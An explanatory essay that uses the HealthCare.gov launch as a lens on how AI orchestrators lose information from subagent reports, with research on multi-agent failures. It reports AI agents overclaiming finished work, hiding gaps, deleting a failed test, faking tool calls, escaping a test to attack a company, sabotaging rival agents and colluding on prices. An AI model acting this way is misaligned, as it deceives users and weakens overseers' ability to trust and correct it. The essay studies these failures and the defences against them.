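ADTmag's *Testing Faulted in Web Site Disaster* (2013) reported that, at a House hearing three weeks after the launch, a CGI Federal executive said that the company's tests of its own parts had been satisfactory and that CMS was responsible for testing the whole system. She and an executive from QSSI's parent company both said that testing of the whole system had begun only in the last two weeks of September. Nextgov's *What went wrong with HealthCare.gov?* (2013) reported that QSSI had told CMS that more testing was necessary, and that the parent company's executive thought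 it should have lasted months. The inspector general found that CMS never completed a full end-to-end test, because the components arrived too late. The Washington Times (2013) reported that a CMS spokeswoman conceded that the system "wasn't tested enough".

On 26 September CMS officials ran a limited test and found that the site could handle far fewer simultaneous users than they had planned for. They drove to Terremark and asked it to double the capacity within 72 hours, which it did. On 1 October about 250,000 people were on the site at once, five times the expected number. Outages began within two hours, and by the end of the day six people had applied and selected a plan.

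The first obstacle was QSSI's account system, because of a misunderstanding about how the parts fitted together. QSSI had based its traffic estimate on the expectation that many visitors would look at plans without opening an account, through a separate tool called the "anonymous shopper". CMS postponed that tool shortly before the launch, but it would have required an account anyway, so QSSI's estimate had been wrong from the start and nobody had corrected it.

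But some faults were inside the parts themselves. The blocked entrance had kept programmers from examining CGI Federal's core software, which had worse problems. For some operations, the software queried its database more than 100 times when one or two queries would have been enough, and the records it fetched were about ten times the ideal size. As a result, it moved at least 500 times as much data as necessary. TurningPoint had reported a high number of coding defects as early as February, so CGI Federal's satisfactory tests of its own parts are not strong evidence that the parts were sound.

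### One integrator and one person in charge

Before the launch, each contractor could monitor only its own system. CGI Federal and QSSI ran separate command centres in different states, and no one could monitor the whole site. A member of the repair team recalled often learning from CNN that the site was down. A government shutdown began on launch day and kept most of the relevant CMS staff at home for 16 days.

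On 22 October HHS put an experienced manager in charge of the repair. CMS made QSSI the systems integrator and moved everyone to a single command centre in Maryland, where technical and policy staff from different employers worked side by side. It bought tools that showed how the whole site was performing. The board that approved software changes had often cancelled its meetings before the launch, but now it met every day.

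| Period | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2013 | About 250,000 simultaneous users; six people selected a plan |
| Early November 2013 | Site working 42 percent of the time |
| 1 December 2013 | Site working over 90 percent of the time; room for more than 35,000 simultaneous users |
| End of March 2014 | 5.4 million people had selected a plan |
| Second enrolment period, from November 2014 | Room for 250,000 simultaneous users; no system outages |

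In December, the repaired site could still hold only about a seventh as many visitors as had arrived on the first day. CMS asked any visitors beyond that number to wait or leave an email address.

The new integrator was not solely responsible for the improvement. Volunteer engineers from leading technology firms arrived in the same weeks, Terremark added equipment, and some staff worked 24-hour shifts. But everyone the inspector general's team interviewed about the integrator agreed that it had improved coordination. One CMS official said this was because staff did not always want to take problems to their leaders, "so the systems integrator did so". The integrator thus took over the step at which earlier warnings had failed.

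QSSI was an odd choice because it had built the part that failed first and would now help judge what was wrong. Boeing had been in a similar position on Future Combat Systems. CMS limited the risk by keeping the decisions for itself and paying for alternatives. It had CGI Federal start work on a replacement for QSSI's account system within weeks of the launch, and by March 2015 it had moved the website to a new account system.

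For the second enrolment period, CMS planned its testing first. It cut about half of the features its managers had requested and stopped all new coding on 7 October 2014, 39 days before the site reopened. In September it tried a new application form on a small group of real customers. When a new account system did not look ready that summer, CMS had time to prepare a substitute.

CMS paid for most of the mistakes because its contract covered CGI Federal's costs, including the hours spent correcting defects, plus a fixed fee. GAO told Congress that CMS refused to pay only about $267,000 in fees, roughly 2 percent of the $12.5 million it paid. CMS replaced CGI Federal with Accenture in January 2014, under a contract that grew from $91 million to over $175 million by June.

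### The power to delay

CMS had removed the conflict of interest that comes with an integrator selling its own parts, but it still had to do the integration, and it had too few people with the skill to do it and no one with clear authority over the whole. The cutters are a harder case because the Coast Guard had capable engineers with an official role, yet construction on both ships still ran ahead of the design. Its managers had done the same in 2004, when they approved the National Security Cutter over their engineers' objections.

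CMS also received a late warning from someone with the right expertise, its chief information security officer, who said on 24 September 2013 that the core system had not had enough security testing. Three days later the head of CMS signed a six-month authorisation to run it anyway. CMS's leaders never formally discussed postponing the launch. The law required only that coverage begin by 1 January 2014, though some staff and contractors believed that it set the launch date.

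The Fast Response Cutter suggests that building early is sometimes a reasonable risk, since waiting also takes time. If the Coast Guard had waited for the structural modelling, it would have lost about 13 months. By going ahead it lost at least nine months and paid $6.9 million, so it may have saved a little time. The losses were limited because most of the design came from a boat that already worked. Building early cost far more on the Offshore Patrol Cutter, which had an unproven crane and a design that was still changing.

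A person who runs several AI coding agents directly, without an orchestrator, has also taken over the integrator's job, including the end-to-end test.

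## What subagents report back to an AI orchestrator

A user who leaves integration to an orchestrator relies on it to notice when the subagents' results do not fit together, and the orchestrator relies mostly on short written reports. At CMS, the senior officials who could have delayed HealthCare.gov never received the technical reviewer's reports of coding defects. An orchestrator can be just as short of information even if every subagent does good work, because the system is designed to keep detail away from it.

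### What goes down and what comes back

Anthropic's 2025 research system answered broad questions by running many searches at once. According to Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI & Humans*, a lead agent on Anthropic's strongest model, Opus, divided the question among subagents on the cheaper Sonnet model and could order another round if the first results were poor. The system beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent on Anthropic's internal research test, a figure cited in Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*. But Anthropic attributed about 80 percent of the differences in performance to the amount of computing used, so much of that lead may have come from using more of it. Research also suited the design because each search could run independently. Anthropic warned that the design was a poor fit for work with "many dependencies between agents", and building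 ships and insurance websites involves many such dependencies.

The table shows who has what in a typical Claude Code run today.

| Material | Subagent | Orchestrator | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's conversation so far | Only if the subagent is a fork | Yes | Yes |
| The brief | Yes | Yes | In the saved transcript |
| Files read, searches and failed attempts | Its own | No | In the saved transcript |
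| Final reports | Its own | All of them, word for word | Often only in summary |

Claude Code's built-in search and planning subagents do not read the project's file of standing instructions, so Anthropic advises users to restate any rule these subagents must follow, such as an order to ignore a certain folder.

A finding can lose detail when the subagent writes its report and again when the orchestrator answers the user. Nested subagents add more steps. An older copy of Anthropic's developer guide forbade nesting, but Claude Code now allows three layers of subagents, so a finding from the lowest layer may go through four rounds of writing before the user reads it.

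Ordinary subagents report to the agent that started them, whereas members of an agent team are separate, longer-lived sessions that can message each other. Teams cost more, according to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*. Messaging helps only if an agent identifies another that needs its findings.

Claude Code itself adds a few facts to a subagent's report, independent of what the subagent writes. If a subagent reaches its limit on the number of turns, the program marks the output as partial. If a server error cuts off a background subagent, the program marks it as failed and includes the error. But these notices cover only interruptions, so a subagent that stops early on its own triggers none of them.

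### Two percent of the material

Suppose an orchestrator starts five subagents, and each reads 50,000 tokens and returns a 1,000-token report. Together they read 250,000 tokens, more than the 200,000 that fit in the research system's context window. The orchestrator receives 5,000 tokens, or 2 percent of that amount. If it then writes a 1,000-token answer, the user receives 0.4 percent. These proportions are realistic. According to Deep Agent SDK's *Subagents Are Context Compression Functions, Not Team Members*, Anthropic describes subagents that use tens of thousands of tokens and return 1,000 to 2,000.

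The orchestrator doesn't need most of the missing 98 percent. In one of Anthropic's examples, a customer-support agent needs an order's status, and a subagent reduces more than 2,000 tokens of order history to between 50 and 100. But a subagent selects what to keep by its relevance to its own task, so two subagents may each leave out details that matter only when their work is combined.

For example, suppose the clinic with the booking service wants to send its reminders by text message, and the orchestrator asks two subagents to find out what two suppliers charge. One reports 4 cents a message and the other 3 cents, and both are right. But the first supplier counts a reminder as one message whatever its length, while the second counts every 160 characters as a separate message. The clinic's reminders are 300 characters long, so each would cost 4 cents from the first supplier and 6 cents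 from the second. The orchestrator recommends the second as cheaper. Each subagent read its supplier's definition of a message but had no reason to report it, because the price list it read contained only one.

Nothing in the two reports would alert the orchestrator. Boeing's averaged progress scores on Future Combat Systems could hide problems in a similar way. The orchestrator's user may also have little control over how much detail the summaries keep. *Context Cartography* (2026) analysed a subagent design that had no setting for summary length and no mechanism for merging reports or removing duplicates.

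Orchestrators also sometimes leave necessary details out of the briefs they give subagents. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an orchestrator had to build AI applications with a coding subagent that saw only the text of each brief and any files left in the workspace. In 29 of 292 builds, or 9.9 percent, the orchestrator had a detail that the subagent needed, such as the exact name of a data field, but left it out of every brief. Most of these cases involved software for compliance reviews. Among the compliance-review builds, those with a missing detail scored 0.18 on average and the others 0.44, though harder builds might both score lower and have more details to leave out.

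Warnings and conditions also seem vulnerable. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) found that requirements, such as needing approval before the next step, weakened as summaries became more compressed. The most compressed versions also represented more handoffs and used wording that implied agreement to deliver, so the study doesn't show that length alone caused the weakening. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) isolates one cause more clearly. Each agent in a chain had to discover rules and pass on notes about them. All six models lost knowledge, mostly because agents summarised earlier summaries. When each agent instead summarised the original record, most of the loss disappeared.

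### Garg's status check

An orchestrator could avoid some of these losses by reading everything its subagents had read. In July 2026, *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) described an orchestrator that read far more than it needed. Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, was using Claude Code with four subagents to restructure part of a program. Three of the subagents ran at the same time, taking about twelve, seven and five and a half minutes, so that part of the work took about twelve minutes instead of twenty-five.

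During the run, the orchestrator suggested checking on the subagents, and Garg agreed. The tool it used fetched a subagent's entire transcript, tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning and tool output, instead of a short status line. The same thing happened on a second check. This material stayed in the orchestrator's context, where it drew attention away from the design decisions the orchestrator needed to remember.

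Garg noticed only that the session had become hard to follow, so he stopped the coding and asked the orchestrator to criticise its own delegation. The orchestrator judged that the transcript dumps had used more tokens than all the reading that the four subagents had duplicated. The dumps did occur, but Garg treats this comparison as a hypothesis because he had no token count for each call and the orchestrator was assessing its own mistake.

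The inquiry also found two problems in how the orchestrator had divided the work. Two subagents were changing the same area of the program, and each had to learn how it worked from scratch. Another subagent ran a command that temporarily sets aside every unsaved change in the shared folder. Others were still writing to that folder, and the command could have removed their half-finished work. Nothing broke, but the subagent would have had little reason to mention the command when reporting that its own task had succeeded.

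Garg responded with four standing rules for the orchestrator:

- Start two to four subagents at a time, and consider merging tasks before starting five or more.
- Do not fetch a transcript to answer a simple question about progress.
- Keep commands that affect the whole project out of concurrent subagents' briefs.
- Treat tasks that need the same files as a reason to combine them.

He set the numbers for his own work with one model, Claude Sonnet 5, and does not offer them as general limits. He also considered making the orchestrator ask his permission before starting any subagent, but rejected this because he expected to end up approving the requests without reading them.

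The incident shows why a longer report is not always better. Anthropic says a model's answers can get worse as its context fills, and Garg thinks the main reason to use subagents, ahead of speed, is to keep clutter away from the orchestrator. But the material that subagents leave out includes the evidence someone would need to check their reports.

### Claims of finished work

A subagent's short report may also be untrue. AI companies now look for false claims of success in the system cards they publish with new models, which describe a model's abilities and risks. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, note that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work in its card for GPT-5.6. In the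 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also acknowledges that the model, as an orchestrator, "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than its earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

Smyth and colleagues asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and compared each final response with the record of what the agent and its subagents had opened. At least one file remained unopened in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, even though a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as opened. In 80.4 percent of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have read everything or did not mention the unopened files.

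The researchers then required six of the models to use subagents in some runs and forbade it in others. Delegation led to more complete reviews. But when delegated reviews still had gaps, the models hid them in 83 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model. For the Claude models, this share was higher with subagents than without.

A false claim of coverage could originate with the orchestrator or with a subagent, and the two cases need different remedies. An agent that works alone has its own list of opened files in its context, so a false claim contradicts something it has already seen. An orchestrator has only its subagents' reports, so it may repeat in good faith a false claim that a folder has been covered. The judges in this study saw the final response and a list of unopened files but not the subagents' messages, so they could not tell whether the orchestrator had exaggerated or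 had passed on a subagent's exaggeration.

These rates come from demanding tasks that the researchers designed to test thoroughness. The most serious cases are much rarer in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2 percent. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete. Some agents claimed approval that their review agents had not given. Better reports from the reviewers would not have prevented this, because the agent above them made the false claim.

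### Unread traces and missing ones

The subagent's transcript would settle most of these questions. In Claude Code, the user can open it from the task list or find the file on disk. While the file exists, leaving it unchecked is a decision about time and attention, but nobody can check it after the 30-day retention period.

The Coast Guard's patrol boat case involved both an unread trace and a missing one. The Coast Guard could have spotted the faulty weather certificate by reading its own paperwork, but it could not have found the lower strength figures in the delivered documents, because Bollinger kept those figures in-house. Someone can be assigned to read a trace that exists, but preventing a missing one requires a change made in advance, such as a longer retention period or a contract that gives the customer the log.

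The agent may also have tampered with the trace. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation group METR into agents that broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Logs are therefore better evidence if the agents cannot edit them.

The orchestrator does not have to read the trace. Smyth and colleagues used a program to list the files that a run opened, without any AI judgement. Such a check could return a single line, like "41 of 50 files opened", so it would not flood the orchestrator's context the way Garg's status check did. But it would not show how carefully the agent read the files. In 17.8 percent of the runs that opened every file, the agents read less than half of the lines.

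### Remedies and their costs

A more precise brief is the easiest remedy. If the orchestrator had asked each subagent what a 300-character reminder would cost, the answers would have been 4 cents and 6 cents. Teaching slides from UT Austin include a model brief for finding out why a document is out of date. The subagent must report the cause, the file and line that prove it, and one minimal fix. It must not redesign anything and must stop after twelve minutes. However, an orchestrator can only specify what it already knows is important, and this one probably would not have made the mistake if it had known that suppliers count messages differently.

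A fork avoids this by giving the subagent the whole conversation. Since it reuses text the system has already processed, it costs less than a new subagent that needs the same background. It also inherits any mistaken assumptions in that conversation, so it is a poor choice for reviewing the work. What the fork reads still stays out of the main conversation, so forking mainly improves the information passed to the subagent.

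Agents retell results less often when they share files. In Anthropic's research system, subagents could write their results to a common file system for other agents to read directly. This fits the finding that summaries written from the original record lose less information. But sharing files also weakens control. Anthropic warns that agents working from a shared store may duplicate each other's work or pursue contradictory approaches. They may also keep responding to each other's notes without making progress, so the designer has to set a time limit or another stopping rule.

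An orchestrator can also require evidence for every claim, such as a quotation or a file and line number, so that it can check a doubtful claim without reading a transcript. If the evidence tripled the length of the five reports, the orchestrator would receive 15,000 tokens instead of 5,000, which is still only 6 percent of the material. But the subagent chooses the evidence, and the orchestrator cannot tell from correct citations which files the subagent never opened.

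A fresh verifier looks at the finished work instead of the reports. Anthropic recommends giving this job to a subagent that has not seen the earlier discussion and so does not share its assumptions. The verifier uses another round of tokens, and its own report can fail to show what it didn't check. Willison describes a subagent that runs a program's tests and reports only the failures, which saves space. But if it skipped half the tests, its report might look the same as if they had all passed.

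For that reason, it is safer to have ordinary software run the tests where possible. Claude Code can run a script whenever the main agent tries to finish, and the script can send the agent back to work if any test fails. The check is independent in that no agent's report affects the result, though an agent that can edit the tests can still weaken it. It finds cross-component failures only if somebody has written a test that runs the components together.

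### Folding subagents back into one agent

The remaining option is to reduce the number of reports by using fewer subagents. Anthropic had already advised against subagents for small jobs, for steps that each need the full result of the previous one, and for simultaneous edits to one file. Its *Building agents* (October 2026) goes further and advises companies to consider moving planners, routers and subject specialists back into a single main agent that loads instructions and tools only when needed. In Anthropic's comparisons across several customers, this arrangement often produced better work than a team of subagents, and was often cheaper and faster.

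Many of the designs that Anthropic criticises copied the customer's organisation chart, with each department building its own subagent. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German report on Anthropic's advice, lists resulting problems that include details lost at handoffs, contradictory instructions, and departments that each test their own part while nobody measures the overall result. HealthCare.gov's contractors tested their parts in the same way. One of Anthropic's customers measured roughly twice the speed after changing its design, but Anthropic does not name its customers, so outsiders cannot examine the comparison.

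Anthropic still recommends subagents in broadly the same situations as before, but a crowded context now counts as a reason only if it measurably harms the results. According to the summary in *Cognition / Devin*, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, holds that a subagent can safely answer a well-defined question but should not make decisions that affect the rest of the program, because it lacks the main agent's context. Under that rule, subagents could look up both suppliers' prices, but the main agent would choose between the suppliers and would still need to learn how each one counts a message.

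An agent working alone has no subagent reports to misread, but it still has to report to the user. In Smyth and colleagues' experiment, the GPT models hid the gaps in nearly all their incomplete reviews, whether or not they had used subagents.

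## Experiments on agents that rely on each other's reports

An orchestrator that sees little of its subagents' work can still compare their reports. Several experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) tested how well agents do this and how groups of agents go wrong together.

### Four scouts, one of them lying

In the experiment closest to an orchestrator's position, one agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not observe. It relied on four scripted scouts. The scouts reported on overlapping parts of the world, so a false report would eventually contradict a true one. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that affected the decision, and nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable.

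Anthropic compared the agents with two simple rules, one that averages all the reports and one that ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it. In the routing task, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62 percent as the bad scout lied more often, while Mythos 5, the best performer, stayed near 85 percent. Newer models did better in every scenario.

The agent could catch the liar only because the reports overlapped. Orchestrators usually avoid overlap because it means reading the same material more than once. But if only one subagent reads each folder, no other report can contradict a false one. Using the second rule would take three subagents per folder. An orchestrator could limit the extra reading by doing this for a tenth of the material, which would increase the total reading by 20 percent. It would still have less chance to learn than the agent in the experiment, which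 dealt with the same scouts repeatedly, because an orchestrator often gets only one report from each subagent.

Some false reports contain errors that a reader could catch without a second source. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number. One source supported its figure with impossible statistics, such as a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points from a sample of 2,400, when the true margin would be about 1.7 points. When the models reviewed that claim by itself, they spotted the flaw at least 95 percent of the time. In the chat, adding impossible statistics to a plausible method shifted the models' estimates about 74 percent as much as adding valid ones did. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that "something seems off" but still gave the source significant weight.

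These were older models, but the result suggests that an orchestrator should examine each report separately before combining them. It should expect false alarms, because the models also criticised every valid claim they reviewed on its own. Giving them a list of the exact statistical checks to run did not help, because where it reduced their trust in the false figures, it also reduced their trust in valid ones.

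### Facts that only one member has

Psychologists use "hidden profile" tasks to study how groups pool information. All members know some facts that favour a wrong choice, and each also knows a private fact. The group can identify the right choice only by combining the private facts.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives the example of a town choosing where to evacuate. All four agents know that West City has supplies, that East Town has volunteers and that a mudslide has blocked the trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is almost level with the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam is about to release more water. The other two know that a supply truck was heading for the East Town tunnel and that a fire has blocked the truck. North Hill, which also has a driveway,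 is therefore the right choice.

Anthropic gave groups of four agents simpler choices between two options, such as job candidates, and ran 400 episodes for each model. The table compares its results with those of Li and colleagues, who tested 15 earlier models on 65 tasks and gave three tasks to groups of people.

| Who decided | Accuracy with every fact, before any discussion | Group accuracy after discussion |
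|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Nearly 100% | About 85% |
| Other Claude models (Anthropic) | Nearly 100% | 17–36% |
| 15 earlier models (Li and colleagues) | 80.7% | 30.1% |
| People (Li and colleagues) | 60.4% | 38.5% |

In Anthropic's two-way choices, tossing a coin would have beaten every model except Mythos 5, because the shared facts pointed the wrong way.

The agents reasoned well enough once all the facts were shared. On 18 tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 agents were right 3.7 percent of the time in ordinary discussion and 92.6 percent when each agent had to disclose everything at the start. When an extra agent acted as secretary and summarised what the others had volunteered, accuracy reached only 24.1 percent. An orchestrator that merely merges its subagents' reports does the same job as the secretary. Accuracy rose to 80 percent without full disclosure when each agent shared one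 or two relevant facts in each of two rounds, along with a reason the favoured answer might be wrong. An orchestrator could put the same request in every brief, and the reports would still be short.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer a mathematical account of when discussion rescues a group that starts out mostly wrong. It uses three rates:

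- *c* is how often an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- *a* is how often an agent that does so then adopts that answer as its own.
- *γ* is the net rate at which open disagreement moves agents towards the right answer.

A small correct minority grows if (1 − *c*)*γ* is greater than *ca*, or equivalently if *c*, the share of disagreements that members hide, is below the threshold *γ*/(*γ* + *a*). If *γ* is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, the group recovers only if its members hide less than about 55 percent of their disagreements. In tests with nine language models, discussion helped less as the share of hidden disagreements rose relative to the threshold.

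Ordinary subagents do not see each other's answers, so they cannot conform to a majority in this way, but they may still leave out information. Mansuri and colleagues found that models that reason before answering tended to share the evidence for their own answer and leave out evidence against it.

### Teams that wrote software

In another experiment, Anthropic set 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. The agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which flaws were real and new. The Mythos Preview team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately in assigned directories found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the team's flaws were outside those directories. Within them, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in cost per flaw. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common, so each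 found some that the other missed. The work suited a team because one agent's missed flaw did not damage another's work.

Building a program together was harder. Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to create a text-based fantasy game that people could play online. Some teams received no set structure, some received defined roles, and some were told to follow assignments from one agent acting as chief executive. These instructions made little difference. All the games were bad, with baffling controls and a speed people could not follow.

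The models differed more in how they shared the code. An agent proposes a change in a pull request, which becomes part of the game when someone merges it. With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 teams opened 876 and 980 pull requests but left most of them unfinished, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while its agents worked on shared files.

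Separate files prevent two agents from overwriting the same line, but their parts can still be incompatible. The clinic's calendar and reminder program could be in different files and still use different time zones. The test of the chief executive is also weak evidence about orchestrators, because this agent was one of up to 80 long-running peers and had little more than a title. The chief operating officer whom CMS put in charge of HealthCare.gov was in a similar position.

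### Copies with the same habits

Agents built on the same model often make the same choice even when they have many options. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program and ran into similar problems.

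Agents with the same habits can overload a system or stop competing within it. In one run, agents competing for a limited service sent 2.4 million job requests, of which the service accepted 117. In a repeated game that rewards cooperation, the agents all betrayed each other at the same moment. In a market game, groups of three to eight sellers with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they still matched each other's public prices to the penny. A user who asks several copies of an agent for bids may therefore get little competition.

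Shared habits also weaken checking. Suppose three subagents examine the same claim, each is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the orchestrator follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8 percent of the time. If all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time, even though their agreement looks reassuring. If two copies share a mistake that the third avoids, the rule of ignoring a scout contradicted by two others would discard the correct report.

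Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested this kind of checker in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. Ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code, half of them wrong, without knowing which model had written them. The three GPT models accepted 68 to 82 percent of their own wrong code, compared with 37 to 52 percent of other models'. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91 percent of its own wrong code and 75 percent of the others'. For the remaining six models, the difference was about five percentage points or less. The GPT models also accepted more of their own correct code, which suggests a general preference for familiar work more than blindness to particular mistakes.

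Switching to a different model would not have solved the problem, because even the best reviewer, Opus 5.5, accepted the right version and rejected the wrong one in only 18.8 percent of matched pairs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), by contrast, the five most serious findings from Claude Opus 5 covered 71.9 percent of known bugs, though agents did up to 25.5 percent worse on a company's own code. The tasks differed in that a reviewer listing five suspicions needs only one to match the bug, while Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers had to accept or reject the whole piece. An orchestrator may therefore learn more by asking a reviewer for specific faults than for a verdict, but it then has to check each one.

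Mixing models offers limited protection. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer are especially likely to make the same errors, but so are accurate models, even from different developers. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied an orchestrator that wrote code and revised it after four reviewers commented. The comments reduced security flaws overall but made certain kinds more common, and using a mixture of models did not remove this effect.

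A test from outside the group helped more. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents chains of twenty coding requests, each building on the last. The agents completed 51 percent of the chains on average on their own. Completion rose to 59 percent when the researchers ran hidden tests, told the agents only that a request had failed, and gave them one chance to fix it.

### Three agents with contradictory orders

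In Anthropic's last experiment, three copies of one model were told to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. Over four hours, agents of every model tested came to treat the others' work as deliberate interference and began to sabotage it. Some locked the others out of the machine. In other runs, all but one agent gave up, or the agents worked out what had happened, apologised and agreed to stop.

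Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model. Mythos 5 ended 98 percent of them in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. More capable models were not always more restrained, since Mythos-class agents often locked out their rivals before making peace.

Each agent had only its own order, so none could have seen the conflict in advance. Whoever wrote all three orders could have seen it, and here Anthropic had created it on purpose. An orchestrator has all its briefs in its context, so it has a fair chance of noticing a contradiction. If three employees each start an agent on the same server, perhaps nobody has all the orders, and the company would need a shared record of who is changing what.

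In many of the truces, the agents asked a person to intervene, which returned the decision to someone who could be held accountable for it. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead held a contest between the three versions, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. One agent looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour its own language. It had the same kind of conflict of interest as Boeing on Future Combat Systems.

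### Hidden facts under a coordinator

Most of the agents in these experiments were peers, and the settings were artificial. Anthropic tested only its own models, often as identical copies facing the same situation, and it expects agents in ordinary use to vary more. The scouts were scripts, so their lies may not resemble a subagent's mistakes.

In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the hidden-information test with a coordinator that questioned one participant at a time and then made the decision. They tested eight models on problems from law, finance, medicine and software. The success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower than when one model had all the necessary facts. It fell by another 19.9 points when participants had to find their facts in documents, as subagents usually do. A coordinator therefore does not remove the difficulty, even when all the participants are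 honest. Park and colleagues did not test unreliable participants.

The coordinator's questions caused part of the trouble. On 59 finance problems, teams did better when participants took turns addressing the whole problem than when a coordinator questioned them. The advantage was 17.8 points when each participant had one fact, and 31.4 points when one participant had nearly all the facts. In the second case, the coordinator's narrow questions drew out only part of what that participant knew. When the researchers replaced those questions with "It is your turn to contribute", the extra disadvantage of using a coordinator in that case disappeared.

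But hearing from everyone can also make results worse. On 44 tax problems, some participants had documents but none of the decisive facts. The final decision-maker succeeded 21.2 percent of the time when it read everyone's messages, and 68.9 percent of the time when the researchers removed those participants' messages.

Training can change how a coordinator questions participants. After training on contracts, with rewards only for good final decisions, a small model questioned every participant in all the test cases, up from 80.6 percent, and its score rose from 12 to 22 percent. On merger agreements, which were not in its training, it still questioned everyone, but its score rose only from 5.1 to 5.6 percent.

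## Experiments on where failures start and whether they can be traced

Park and colleagues had planted the facts themselves, so they knew which ones their coordinator had missed. After an ordinary failed run, someone has to work out from the trace what went wrong. Researchers first sorted such failures into types. More recently, they have tried to identify the agent at fault and the exact step where it erred.

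### Counting failures by type

In 2025 Cemri and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems that many later studies use. They derived its 14 failure types from about 150 traces and then applied them to more than 1,600. The models were from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, so the shares below are mainly of historical interest. These shares appear in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which describes them as rates in its own runs, although they match the Berkeley figures.

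| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%); ignoring the task's instructions (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%); drifting off the task (7.4%); withholding information (0.8%) |
| Verification | 23.5% | Approving wrong output (9.1%); checking too little or not at all (8.2%); stopping early (6.2%) |

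The tiny share attributed to withheld information is surprising given the experiments with hidden facts. The counting method may explain it, because someone labelling a trace can see when an agent repeats a step but has nothing to label when no agent mentions a fact.

Some failures also fit MAST's types poorly. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) matched three failed forecasts to MAST. In one, the later stages of a pipeline settled on a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had found any real evidence. This was a clear verification failure. In another, criticism from peers suppressed a minority view. In the third, the agents settled on a midpoint between their estimates, a failure that matched no single type.

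### How much blame falls on the orchestrator

In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built four systems with GPT-4o as the orchestrator, for writing research reports, coding, browsing the web and answering questions from retrieved documents. They read the failed runs and attributed each failure either to the orchestrator's planning and routing or to a subagent's use of its tools.

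The orchestrator was at fault in 67.7 percent of failures on average. Its share reached 79.0 percent in the document system, where it often failed to reconcile conflicting reports from its subagents. Its share was lowest, at 63.8 percent, in web browsing, where subagents ran into broken image links and unexpected pages.

These figures should be discounted somewhat, for three reasons. With only two labels, a mismatch between two good parts has to count as a planning error. That seems right for the clinic's time zones, but it means that a high share for the orchestrator partly results from how the labels are defined. Zhu and colleagues add that an orchestrator can often work around a subagent's error by doing more work itself. If it then loses track of the task, the failure appears to be the orchestrator's. GPT-4o also dates from 2024.

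The same study tested newer orchestrators on 679 artificial tasks with seven subagents. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got the most individual steps right, 60.8 percent, and scored highest at detecting and recovering from subagents' errors, but it finished only 29.3 percent of the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 53.3 percent of steps right and finished 44.1 percent of the tasks. An orchestrator can be good at catching its subagents' mistakes and still fail to complete the overall task.

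More reasoning did not help either. GPT-5 got 25.1 percent of steps right on a high reasoning setting and 30.2 percent on a low one, which used about 69 percent fewer tokens. Zhu and colleagues think the model's own reasoning crowded out its instructions and the subagents' reports, much as the transcripts did in Garg's session.

### With and without a coordinator

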